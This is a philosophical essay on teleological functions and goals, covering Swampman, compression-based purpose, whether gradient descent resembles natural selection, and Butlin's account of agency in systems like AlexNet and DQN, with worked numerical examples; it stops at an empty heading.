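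An ordinary heart meets the conditions because it circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body grows and maintains it, and the body also has other organs, such as lungs and kidneys. Swampman's heart comes close to meeting them. His body didn't produce it, but starts to feed and repair it at once, and the heart soon contains proteins that his body has made.

*Against Organizational Functions* (2022) objects that accounts of this kind are too liberal about what has a function. Other critics think these accounts also miss some functions. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, gives the example of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that changes the brains and behaviour of mice in ways that help it spread. Infected mice may lose their fear of cats, and the parasite breeds in cats. The changed behaviour seems to have the function of spreading the parasite, but it doesn't help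 maintain the mouse, or the combined system of mouse and parasite, which ends when a cat eats the mouse.

Sperm raises a similar problem, because it doesn't keep alive the animal that produces it. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply that parents and offspring share one continuing organisation, which sperm helps to maintain. Artiga and Martínez argue in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* that a reply like this turns the theory back into a historical one. If the system is a lineage of donkeys, saying that semen has helped to maintain the lineage that now produces it is much the same as saying that this donkey has semen because semen helped its ancestors to reproduce.

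In *Functions, organization and etiology. A reply to Artiga and Martinez*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) say that the relevant system is a network of mutual dependence, described without reference to time, rather than the lineage. Donkeys and semen, for example, depend on each other, whichever came first.

A defender could try the same reply for the parasite, since the altered mice and the parasites depend on each other. But then the self-maintaining "system" would include many animals of two species, some of which it destroys. The defender would need a reason to count all this as one system. If the only reason is that the mouse's behaviour obviously has a function, then the defender is using judgements about functions to decide where the system ends, when the theory was supposed to identify functions by looking at the system.

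### Does history come in anyway?

In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues that the best-known supposedly ahistorical theories rely on history. He grants that someone could call every effect of a thing its function without appealing to history, but his argument is about theories that distinguish functions from accidents and allow for malfunction.

The propensity theory relies on the idea of a natural habitat. Bigelow and Pargetter say that if a creature's surroundings suddenly change, its natural habitat is at first still the old one. If the Arctic ice melted, for example, the polar bear's natural habitat would still be an icy one for a while. Garson suspects that a natural habitat is the kind of place where a species has recently done well. In that case neither Swampman nor anything in the five-minute-old world has a natural habitat, so they would have no functions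 under this theory either. If the theory referred to a creature's present surroundings instead, a drowning man's lungs would no longer be for breathing.

Boorse's theory relies on what is typical. If a disease damaged nearly everyone's heart, pumping well would no longer be typical, so a weak heart would no longer count as diseased. Boorse answers that what is typical depends on the past as well as the present. If the earth went dark for two days and most people couldn't see, seeing would still be a normal function of the eye. He says the relevant period should be longer than "a lifetime or two" and might include millennia. Garson thinks causal-role theorists need the same answer if they say that a part malfunctions when it can't do what other parts of its type do.

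Some causal-role theorists have suggested instead that a part malfunctions when it can't do what people want it to do. Garson replies that he would prefer not to need sleep and would like retractable metal claws, but nothing is wrong with his body because it needs sleep or lacks claws. For an unmet preference to count as a malfunction, it would have to come with a reasonable expectation, and he thinks the only basis for such an expectation is what hands usually do.

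This argument doesn't show that every function needs a history. Boorse can say that he needs history only to explain what is *normal*. Swampman's heart is pumping now, and this contributes to his survival, so it is performing a function. Boorse accepts the consequence that a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping.

Even malfunction doesn't always require a history. If the world had begun five minutes ago, nearly all hearts would still pump, and the few that couldn't would be abnormal compared with the rest. This comparison doesn't help when most hearts have failed, or when the only heart of its kind has never worked, as could happen in a duplicate of a person formed by chance in a swamp. A theory that ignores history must then either deny that anything has gone wrong or find another standard for how the heart should work.

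### The shortest description

Researchers in agent foundations, who look for mathematical accounts of agents and their goals, have considered whether a thing's structure could provide that standard. In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, John Wentworth proposes that a thing's purpose appears in the thing's shortest description.

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take up a lot of paper, but a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no such program. Wentworth is interested in programs of this form:

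argmax over *x* of objective(*x*), subject to constraints(*x*)

This means "find the *x* that scores highest on the objective while meeting the constraints". Wentworth says a thing is well modelled as having been optimised for that objective if such a program can generate it using far fewer bits than any other kind of program.

One example in the dialogue is a collection of driftwood. Suppose somebody spends decades gathering pieces that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Wentworth thinks the pile has the purpose of fitting together, although the pieces had no such purpose while they were scattered around the world. The same goes for a pile that washes ashore by chance. If the pieces then drift apart, the case for a purpose gradually weakens.

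An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 20 pieces, and describing them as "pieces that fit together into a sphere" takes 500 fewer bits than describing each shape separately. When the pieces are in a pile of their own, a fit this good is roughly 2 to the power of 500 times more likely if somebody chose them to fit than if they came together by chance. But if they are scattered among a billion other pieces, the description must also specify which 20 it means. That takes about 537 bits, which is more than the 500 saved, so one would expect some sets of 20 to fit this well by luck.

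The step from "fits together" to "optimised to fit together" is harder. The pieces of a smashed vase also fit together, but the shortest description of them is probably "a vase, broken along these lines", which doesn't mention an objective. A wooden ball that broke up at sea would leave driftwood like Wentworth's. Under the proposal, the driftwood has a purpose only if describing it with an objective is shorter than describing it as a broken object, and Wentworth acknowledges that his claim about the driftwood is not trivial.

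His other example is a neural network trained to play Go. One could send a message giving the number of layers, the size of each layer and the loss used in training, instead of listing all the weights. This wouldn't recover the exact weights, because training starts from random numbers and many different settings play equally well. If one in every 2^*k* possible settings plays Go as well as this network does, then stating how well it plays shortens the message by about *k* bits, but the remaining information about the weights must still be included. Wentworth expects that remainder to be properly random if the starting numbers were, so it couldn't be shortened further. He also suggests looking for a choice among high-scoring options rather than the single best one, since real optimisation usually stops short of the best.

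A network that has the same weights as a trained one by luck has the same shortest description, and therefore the same purpose. Swampman's heart also has a function, though it has none under selected-effects theories. Describing the heart as a good pump easily explains its one-way valves, while describing it as a good noisemaker does not. This would still be true if people valued the thumping noise, as in Searle's example.

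The proposal even allows for some failures. The shortest description of a heart with a torn valve may be "a good pump, except for this valve". A swamp heart that has never beaten could count as a failed pump in the same way. But an exact model of a heart attack victim's heart could also count as a failed pump, even though it does what its maker intended.

### Whose language?

Steve, another participant in the dialogue, objects that a rock is compressible too, given the laws of physics and the rock's initial state. Physicists can write those laws as an optimisation problem, the minimisation of a quantity called the action. Wentworth replies that we should treat physics as known and ask whether a *further* objective makes the description shorter.

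What counts as optimised then depends on what the describer already knows. "Plays Go well" is a short description for someone who knows Go, but anyone else would also need the rules. Wentworth accepts that agents with different background knowledge could regard different things as optimised.

The description language matters too. If K_A(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x* in language A, then for any two general-purpose programming languages A and B there is a constant *c* such that

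|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*.

A program in one language can always include a translator for the other. If an objective shortens a description by a million bits and the translators take up only ten thousand, it will still shorten the description after a change of language. But "catch flies" and "catch food" might differ by only a few bits, so the choice of language could determine which is shorter.

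The participants concede most of this. Steve says the choice of language involves plenty of subjectivity, and both he and Ramana Kumar expect that several different objectives may do about equally well. Kumar defends the measure as objective *given* a starting point, such as an existing mind or culture. Whether an objective shortens the description from that starting point is a fact that people can be wrong about.

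Cummins's causal roles are objective in the same limited sense. The compression account leaves much less to the observer's choice, because taking an interest in noise doesn't make a heart any easier to describe as a noisemaker. But on this account purpose still depends partly on the observer, since an object's purpose could change if a community acquired new concepts, even if the object and its past stayed the same.

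Steve also wonders whether the account explains why a heart is *supposed* to pump, or only why it looks like the result of optimisation. Kumar suggests that when something works for things we care about, it is supposed to keep working. That answer appeals to what we care about, which Searle thought was the source of purposes.

### A sum written in gas

Abram Demski distinguishes historical from structural optimisation. Something is historically optimised if an optimising process actually shaped it. It is structurally optimised if assuming that it was optimised predicts its features well, whatever its past. The selected-effects theory requires historical optimisation, while Wentworth's proposal requires only structural optimisation. An ordinary heart is optimised in both senses, but Swampman's heart is optimised only structurally.

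Demski tests the distinction between historical and structural optimisation by considering meaning instead of function. The universe contains so much gas, with atoms constantly rearranging, that some patch of it will at some point spell out "1+1=2". This pattern means nothing if meaning requires historical optimisation, but it seems to be a true statement of arithmetic if structural optimisation is enough.

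One could object that random motion predicts the behaviour of gas far better than the idea that gas writes sums. Demski doubts that this objection works. Random motion is the better predictor for gas in general, but we need to be able to judge things individually, and this patch of gas, at this moment, is just what we would expect of something that writes sums.

The driftwood calculation suggests a different objection, that the description should also include the patch's location in the universe. Specifying the location would take about as many bits as the sum saves, so the gas would no longer look optimised. But the same rule would count against Swampman, because in a universe so vast that a duplicate of Davidson forms somewhere by chance, specifying his location would use up all the bits saved by describing his heart as a pump. The gas therefore keeps its meaning unless we count the location,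 which would also deprive Swampman's heart of its function.

A defender of structural accounts could separate the two cases by requiring some mechanism that produces or uses the symbols, which Swampman's brain has and the gas lacks. But a pocket calculator that formed by chance in the same cloud would also meet this requirement.

Demski thinks we can choose either of the two kinds of optimisation. On structural accounts, Swampman's heart has a function, but either some pure coincidences must also have purposes, or which ones do must depend on how we choose to describe them. Historical accounts rule out purposes for these coincidences, but they also rule out a function for Swampman's heart.

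## Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Under a historical theory, a trained network has functions only if training is the right kind of history. The comparison between copied and lucky weights depended on the assumption that it is, but gradient descent differs from natural selection in ways that may matter.

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce. An ordinary training run repeatedly overwrites the weights of a single network, which doesn't compete with other networks or reproduce.

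The changes also come about differently. Biologists call mutations blind because a mutation is no more likely to happen when it would be useful. Flies biting a plain zebra don't make her foals more likely to have stripes. Many mutations do harm, and selection removes them afterwards. In gradient descent, the program calculates which way to move each weight before moving any, so there are far fewer bad changes to remove.

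One could say that gradient descent selects the best of all the small steps the network could take next, but only in the sense that a driver selects a route from a map. The program never takes the other steps, whereas zebras without stripes existed and left fewer foals because flies bit them.

These differences may not be decisive. Garson points out that philosophers have argued since at least 1972 that several kinds of selection can each create functions. Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that gradient descent and evolution are more alike than they seem.

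### Blind changes that follow the slope

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, trained networks by random mutation and proved that, on average, the weights move as they would under gradient descent. Their procedure needs only one network:

1. Calculate the network's loss, *U*.
2. Add a small random number to every weight. These numbers come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².
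3. Calculate the loss again. If it has not gone up, keep the mutated network. If it has gone up by Δ*U*, keep the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), and otherwise restore the old one.
4. Repeat.

The program therefore keeps a mutant with probability min(1, e^(−βΔ*U*)). A larger β makes the program stricter. It keeps every mutant if β is zero, and only mutants that do at least as well as the network they came from if β is infinite.

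For small mutations and finite β, the average change in a weight *x* at each step is

−(βσ²/2) × (slope of *U* with respect to *x*).

Gradient descent changes *x* by minus the slope times a number called the learning rate. So on average, the mutating network follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

Suppose a network has only one weight, *x*, and its loss is *U* = (*x* − 3)²/2, so the best value of *x* is 3. At *x* = 0 the slope is −3. Let β = 1 and σ = 0.01. A typical mutation then moves *x* up or down by about 0.01. A move up lowers the loss, so the program always keeps it. A move down raises the loss by about 0.03, so the program keeps it with probability e^(−0.03), or about 97%. The average of the two is

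(0.01 − 0.97 × 0.01)/2 = 0.00015,

and the formula gives the same answer, 0.00005 × 3 = 0.00015. None of the mutations is aimed at 3. The weight drifts towards 3 only because the program throws away about 3% of the moves in the wrong direction.

At each step, this drift is tiny compared with the random movement of about 0.01. But random moves partly cancel out, so after *n* steps they add up to about 0.01 × √*n*, while the drift adds up to 0.00015 × *n*. If the slope stayed at −3, the drift would equal the random movement after about 4,400 steps.

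Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result with small but finite mutations. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, keeping only mutants whose loss had not gone up. The average of 1,000 runs was close to gradient descent, although the largest weights differed somewhat. A network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters gave a similar result. In another test they set β to 1,000, which let some harmful mutations through. Individual runs then looked very little like gradient descent, but their average still resembled it. If the mutations are too large, even the average stops matching gradient descent, although the network may still learn.

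Blind mutation is also much slower in a large network, because each mutation changes every weight at once and the program can only keep or reject all the changes together. If the loss depends equally steeply on each of a billion weights, the drift in each weight would take roughly three billion steps to match the noise, even with β infinite. Gradient descent moves every weight in a useful direction on the first step.

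### The Price equation

A more general comparison starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w* Δθ).

Here θ is the value of the trait and Δθ̄ is the change in its average. An individual's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The first term, a covariance, measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

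Suppose half the beetles in a population have horns 1 mm long, the other half have horns 3 mm long, and the long-horned beetles leave three times as many offspring. The relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and their covariance with horn length is 0.5 mm. If the offspring's horns match their parents' exactly, the average length rises from 2 mm to 2.5 mm. If every offspring's horns are 0.1 mm shorter than its parent's, the second term is −0.1 mm and the average rises only to 2.4 mm.

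The covariance also equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a line fitted to fitness against the trait. For the beetles, the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.5. Selection therefore changes the average trait more when fitness depends more steeply on the trait or when the trait varies more. If the beetles' horns were all the same length, selection could not change that length, however useful longer horns would be.

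Frank generalises this to what he calls a universal law of learning:

Δθ = **M***f* + *b* + ξ.

The "force" *f* is the slope of performance. The "metric" **M** determines how far a given slope moves each parameter. The "bias" *b* covers changes that don't come directly from the current slope, and ξ is random noise that averages zero. In natural selection, **M** contains the variances and covariances of the traits. In gradient descent, **M** is the learning rate, the same for every weight, and *b* and ξ are zero. Other training methods use a more complicated **M**, or put momentum from earlier steps into *b*.

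To get from a population to a single network, Frank imagines the population's members becoming more and more alike. The fitted line's slope then becomes the ordinary gradient. But the variance falls to zero and can no longer supply **M**, so Frank has the algorithm's designer choose or calculate it instead. He argues that this doesn't change the update, which depends on what **M** and *f* are, not on where they came from.

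A selected-effects theorist does care where they came from. Suppose we apply Price's equation to a training run, treating the network as a population of one. Its relative fitness is 1 and there is no variation, so the covariance is zero. The whole change falls into the second term, as the shrinking of the beetles' horns did, so none of the network's improvement counts as the result of selection.

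Frank describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change", and it fits many things besides evolution. He uses Price's equation to describe how a scientist revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses given new data. Probabilities replace frequencies, and a hypothesis's success in predicting the data replaces fitness, but hypotheses don't have offspring. Similarly, Fernando (2012) observes that most of the mechanisms in selectionist theories of the brain copy nothing, yet all of them fit Price's covariance framework. So fitting the equation is no evidence of reproduction, and the single network shows that it's no evidence of competition either.

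### A population that climbs a slope

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, finds both of these results unsatisfactory as accounts of evolution. He accepts the mathematics of Whitelam and colleagues but calls the result "scientifically inert" for biologists, because the rule for keeping mutants comes from physics, where β is inverse temperature. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and to match this, either the "temperature" or the mutation rate in that model would have to change on a schedule. Grimmer sees no biological reason why it should. He calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative" because it classifies the parts of an algorithm but doesn't identify an evolutionary process that would produce the algorithm. Frank also adds the noise without deriving it from anything in evolution.

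Grimmer starts instead from a large population that reproduces asexually. Each individual's genotype is a list of numbers, like a network's weights. In every generation, fitter individuals leave more offspring, and each offspring differs from its parent by a blind mutation with variance μ². Suppose the genotypes form a narrow bell-shaped cluster with average φ and variance *s*². Selection and mutation then have approximately these effects:

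- new φ = φ + *s*² × (slope of the logarithm of fitness at φ)
- new *s*² = *s*² + μ²

If the logarithm of fitness is minus the loss, the first line is gradient descent with the population's variance as its learning rate. With the loss from the earlier example and a variance of 0.00005, the average moves from 0 to 0.00015, the same drift as the mutating network's. The average moves because individuals with slightly higher values of *x* leave slightly more offspring, and nothing in the population has to calculate a slope.

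According to the second line, however, the variance keeps growing, and eventually the approximation fails. Grimmer deals with this by following only part of the population. He divides the cluster into narrower clusters, picks one at random and follows its descendants until it is time to divide again. The narrower clusters have different averages, so picking one shifts φ by a random amount. This is a form of genetic drift, the changes that populations undergo through the luck of sampling. The variance of the shift has to be

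μ² − (new *s*² − old *s*²).

The noise has the same variance as the mutations if the learning rate stays constant, but there must be more noise if the learning rate falls, because the program is then following a narrower part of the population. The learning rate can't rise by more than μ² in a generation, since mutation is the only source of extra variance.

Grimmer concludes that many training algorithms would be faithful simulations of evolution if people added this noise. As he acknowledges, Kucharavy and colleagues had already derived a simple version of gradient descent from population genetics in 2023. His derivation also covers methods that take longer steps in some directions than in others. These methods correspond to populations that vary more in the directions where the steps are longer.

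Adding noise isn't enough to model Adam, a very widely used training algorithm, as selection. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and continues in that direction even where the gradient is zero. An evolving population can't do this, because when all the variants are equally fit, only genetic drift can move its average. Grimmer's modified Adam uses past gradients to stretch the cluster of variants along the direction in which it has been moving. This strengthens selection along that direction, but only if fitness still varies along it. The cluster's shape also can't depend on the current gradient, although Adam's step sizes do, so Grimmer uses only gradients from earlier steps.

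He tried both versions on a standard test with a narrow, curved ridge leading to a peak. Both completed it, while plain gradient ascent with noise mostly wandered at random.

Developers don't normally add Grimmer's noise. Ordinary training is somewhat random, because the program usually calculates each step from a different small batch of examples, but Grimmer treats this variation as a changing environment and requires drift as well. By his standard, most training runs don't faithfully simulate evolution, though they could with a modest change.

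### The same path with a different history

Even a faithful simulation of evolution need not contain the history it simulates. Grimmer's program stores a cluster's average and variance but not its individuals, and no individuals are born or die while it runs. Grimmer insists that his clusters are "real collections of individuals", which is right if the program is modelling a real population. But when someone uses it to train a network, there are no such individuals.

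There is another reason, from physics, not to rely on matching equations. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from an earlier one about particles, replacing a particle's position with the weights and the forces on it with the loss. A speck of dust settling in a warm liquid, jostled by molecules, obeys roughly the same equation as the mutating network. If obeying the equation were enough for selection, the speck would have been selected for being near the bottom.

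The result about averages is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns the average of many mutation runs. When β was 1,000, no individual run looked much like that average. Usually, no run produces the average network at all. Selected-effects theories base a particular thing's function on what happened to its ancestors, which an average doesn't have.

Gradient descent has its best chance of counting as selection under Garson's theory, where a trait can get a function just by outlasting its rivals within a population. The mutation procedure arguably passes this test. Each step compares two networks, the old one and the mutant, and the program can keep only one. When a mutant wins because its loss is lower, it outlasts its rival because of what it does. The population is very small, but the losing network actually existed and the program measured its loss.

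Gradient descent doesn't pass in the same way. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the weight in the earlier example from 0 to 0.3. The program never builds a network with a weight of −0.3 and measures its higher loss. The new weight replaces the old one, but not because it has done better, since the program doesn't check whether it has. With a learning rate of 2.5, the weight would jump from 0 to 7.5 and the loss would rise from 4.5 to about 10.1, but the program would still continue from 7.5.

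Developers often train several networks and keep the one that does best. This is selection among rivals that actually existed, but a choice among ten candidates can explain very little about how a billion weights are arranged.

Reinforcement learning is more promising, because it involves trying things out. Garson gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a milder one. The infant tried both cries, and one outlasted the other because of its effect. A program learning a video game likewise makes both good and bad moves. It may still use gradients to adjust its weights, but it actually made the moves that it later gave up. In supervised learning, by contrast, training can push a network towards an answer it has never given.

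### Competition inside one network

A network's parts may compete with each other even when the network has no rivals, just as synapses compete within one brain. Consider a tiny network whose output is the sum of two pathways, A and B. Each pathway passes an input through two weights in a row, so its strength, *p*, is the product of the two weights. The input to A is 2, the input to B is 1, and the correct output is also 2. The error, *e*, is the amount by which the output falls short:

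*e* = 2 − (2*p*_A + *p*_B).

If the two weights in each pathway start out equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent makes the strengths grow at these rates:

- growth of *p*_A = 4*e* × *p*_A
- growth of *p*_B = 2*e* × *p*_B

Each pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, as an animal population does when food is plentiful. The growth of both pathways also depends on the same error, which shrinks as either grows. If both strengths start at 0.01, A grows about 95-fold and B about 10-fold by the time the error is gone. Without A, B would grow 200-fold.

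So the pathways do affect each other's prospects. Garson might say that nothing has been selected, because B is still there and he doesn't count strengthening alone. But many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training then ends with a small remaining error, which is enough to sustain A against the decay but not B, so B fades away. Without A, B would have survived as long as the decay was weak.

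This looks a lot like the selection of synapses. One pathway outlasts another because it does more to reduce the error, and reducing the error uses up something both pathways need to grow. Garson could object that an error isn't a resource in the way food is. A more practical difficulty is that the pathways in a large network share most of their weights, so it may be unclear which things are competing. Gradient descent can therefore produce selection among a network's parts, but it doesn't follow that it has selected every useful part.

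### Learning from feedback

Another approach is to deny that functions need selection. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) builds on the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a feature can get a function from any of several processes that "stabilise" it, meaning that it persists because of its effects. These processes include natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival.

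Shea gives a list because general formulas such as Wright's have tended to count too much as functional, including the split in Boorse's gas hose. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about the same outcome in varied circumstances. The split in the hose isn't part of any such process.

The weight in the earlier example shows how stabilisation works. Gradient descent brings *x* to 3 because lower values gave a higher loss, not because the value 3 has already done anything useful. But *x* then *stays* at 3 because of what it does there. The loss is as low as it can be and the slope is zero, so the program leaves the weight alone. If the training data changed and 5 became the best value, the program would move the weight again.

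If a weight never affects the loss, its slope is always zero and, without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value throughout training. It persists just as the useful weight does, but not because of its effects, so on Shea's account it has no function. The account therefore provides a way to distinguish functions from accidents without any rival networks.

Butlin identifies five elements that natural selection and learning from feedback have in common. He applies them to learning systems in general, and they can be set out for zebras and for AlexNet, a network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories:

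| Element | Zebras | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | The population, with its traits | The network, with its weights |
| An environment | The plains and their flies | The training images and their labels |
| Inputs | The conditions that each generation faces | An image |
| Outputs | What the zebras' traits do, such as deterring flies | A probability for each category |
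| Feedback | How many foals the zebras leave | How far the probabilities are from the correct label |

In both cases the feedback determines which features persist. Butlin holds that a stabilised feature has the function of producing whatever effect caused it to be stabilised. For example, a pattern of activity inside AlexNet may occur when the input is a picture of a panda and make the network answer "panda". Training tends to preserve combinations of weights that work like this because they produce correct answers, so producing the answer "panda" is part of their function.

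The five elements also help distinguish a network's weights, which training stabilises near a low point of the loss, from a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin and stays there. A weight lasts because of what it makes the network do and how the training program scores the result. The ball stays because the forces on it balance, and it produces no output that the basin then responds to.

Butlin admits that the analogy between selection and learning is imperfect, and the table shows one weak point. A zebra's stripes change what happens to the zebra, whereas AlexNet's answers don't affect which image comes next, so their only relevant effect is on their own score. Butlin thinks this is enough for functions, though he requires a more specific kind of learning for goals. He adds that learning processes themselves always have a function, which comes from evolution or designers, and that this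 should make us more confident that their products are subject to standards of success.

A strict selected-effects theorist could complain that Shea and Butlin have just added learning to the list to get the answer they want. Shea and Butlin can reply much as Garson did when he dropped the copying requirement. Stabilisation separates functions from accidents and helps explain why a feature is still there. It also allows for failure, since damage to a weight after training wouldn't change what had stabilised the feature that weight belongs to.

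Timing complicates the comparison with natural selection. Natural selection explains a zebra's stripes by what stripes did for earlier zebras. Gradient descent produces each new set of weights before testing it, and training usually stops with an update, so the program may never calculate a training loss for the exact weights that people go on to use. If functions belonged to exact sets of weights, the finished network might have no functions.

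This is less of a problem if functions belong to features that last through many updates, such as AlexNet's way of recognising pandas. Every zebra also has a new combination of genes, but zebras have had stripes for many generations. A feature that first appeared in the last few updates would be more like the first stripes that deterred flies, which were useful but did not yet have the function of deterring them.

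## When does a system with functions also have goals?

A heart that pumps badly is failing to perform its function, but it isn't pursuing a goal. Training might likewise give functions to parts of a neural network without giving the network any goals.

AlexNet, the network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, is a whole system, not a part of one like the heart, and its labels can be right or wrong. Yet Butlin thinks that it performs a function, as the heart does, and pursues no goal. If that is right, having a goal takes more than being a whole system with a standard of success.

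### What a desire is for

Historical theories give a fairly simple account of goals for creatures that have desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the function of producing. Suppose people can form a desire for food because that desire made their ancestors eat, which kept them alive. The desire's function is then to make people eat, and eating satisfies it. Learning can also select desires, through reward instead of survival. Millikan similarly treats desires as representations whose function is to bring about what they represent.

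Some desires don't seem to fit a selected-effects theory. A desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree is too new to have a history of selection, and a desire for sunny weather can't bring about sunny weather. Papineau could reply that concepts acquire their contents in more ordinary desires and beliefs, and that people then combine these concepts in new ways. According to the encyclopedia entry, this reply still needs to be worked out in detail.

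The desire for food also has a chain of useful effects, from moving the limbs to absorbing nutrients and having more offspring. Papineau has tried to identify the right one by choosing the most immediate effect of the desire as a whole. This rules out absorbing nutrients and having more offspring, but critics doubt that it always leaves only one effect.

This account explains what a desire is for, but applying it to an AI system first requires finding a state in the network that plays the role of a desire. An account that starts from learning and behaviour avoids this step.

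### The bird and the red pellets

Fred Dretske held that an action is a piece of behaviour governed by thought, and that this kind of government requires learning. In Butlin's summary, an output counts as an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
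3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

In one example, a bird pecks at things as it explores, and its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird's brain connects that state to pecking. If the state had occurred when gravel was in view instead, the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird now performs the action of eating them.

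*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) explains the distinction behind this view. A drop in room temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater, but somebody's earlier work explains why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske calls that work a structuring cause. He thinks we are asking for a structuring cause when we ask why somebody did something. In the bird's case, the structuring cause includes the fact that its internal state was correlated with red pellets.

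Dretske's view also accounts for desire. In the simplest case, to want something is to tend to form such connections when a movement leads to that thing. The bird wants tasty pellets in the sense that getting them strengthens the behavior that produced them.

Ludwig objects that when we ask for someone's reasons, we don't seem to be asking about their distant past. If you became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what he did by his beliefs and desires. Ludwig also argues, against Dretske, that the bird's state acquires the function of indicating red pellets only once it has come to cause pecking, so having that function can't be why it came to cause pecking.

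The second objection is serious for Dretske, who wanted to show that what we think affects what we do. It is a weaker objection to using his conditions to sort systems into agents and non-agents. Selected-effects theorists had to concede something similar about hearts, since having a function doesn't make a heart pump.

Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One answer is that otherwise thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own. He suggests that agents may also need some independence from what their designers knew, but he mostly just grants Dretske the learning requirement.

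### AlexNet and DQN

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. AlexNet meets them because it learns to answer "panda" in response to a pattern of activity, and learns this only because the pattern goes with pandas. Under these conditions, labelling a panda is an action and AlexNet is an agent.

Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a system from the same period that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN's input is the pixels on the screen, its output is the equivalent of a joystick movement, and its reward is any change in the game score. It learns each game separately and loses its skill at one when it learns another.

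Both systems are neural networks that learn from feedback, but AlexNet's feedback includes the right answer and DQN's does not. DQN's moves also affect what it sees next. If DQN steers its character off a ledge, the next screen shows the result, whereas mistaking a panda for a bus doesn't change which picture AlexNet sees next.

DQN therefore has to learn that some moves are worth making because of the situations they lead to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and makes it the mark of an agent. On his account, a system is an agent if and only if:

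1. Some of its outputs depend on its inputs in a way that comes from a process involving learning.
2. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences that process, and the process has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

Butlin intends his account of agency to be an account of goals as well, so that all agents have goals and nothing else does. AlexNet, an image classifier, gives the answers it does because its training favored individual answers that matched their labels. DQN, which plays video games, makes the moves it does because its training favored moves that contributed to the score over a stretch of play. Butlin thinks that explanations of the second kind attribute a goal to the whole system.

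### How a later reward changes an earlier move

DQN's method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow, in total, from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move, it calculates an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

*R* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the new state, and *a*′ is the action that currently looks best in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms give a new estimate of the move's value, and the error is the difference between the new and old estimates. The program then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

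Suppose a player can pick up either a coin or a key. The coin pays 1 point and ends the round. The key pays nothing but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest pays 10 points and ends the round. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let the program correct half of the error each time. If the player takes the key in two rounds running, the estimates change like this:

| Round | Error for taking the key | New estimate for the key | Error for opening the chest | New estimate for the chest |
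|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

In the first round, only the estimate for the chest rises. In the second, taking the key leads to a room that now looks valuable, so the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1. From now on, a player that picks the action with the higher estimate will take the key, although the key has never earned a point. With more practice, the estimate for the key approaches 9.

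If γ were zero, the program would ignore everything after the immediate reward. The estimate for the key would stay at zero, so the player would learn to take the coin. This player would still learn from reward, but not from where its moves lead, so it presumably wouldn't meet Butlin's second condition.

Q-learning passes credit backwards from the chest to the key, but Butlin accepts other methods too. R-Max learns where each action leads and then looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many rounds and averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing which state came next. In all three methods, the consequences of a move for later play affect whether the system learns to make it.

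Butlin tries to show that machine-learning researchers are right to call reinforcement learners "agents". *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against reading much into the word. Researchers were already using it by 1995, before the era of deep learning, so they can't have chosen it based on knowledge of what kind of thinking reinforcement learning produces in large networks.

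Butlin's argument doesn't depend on the word alone, since Q-learning does differ from AlexNet's training in the way he describes. But the warning is a reminder of how little a "goal" involves on his account. DQN does little reasoning before it moves, and Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between acting for a goal and acting out of habit.

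### Slot machines, planners and frozen networks

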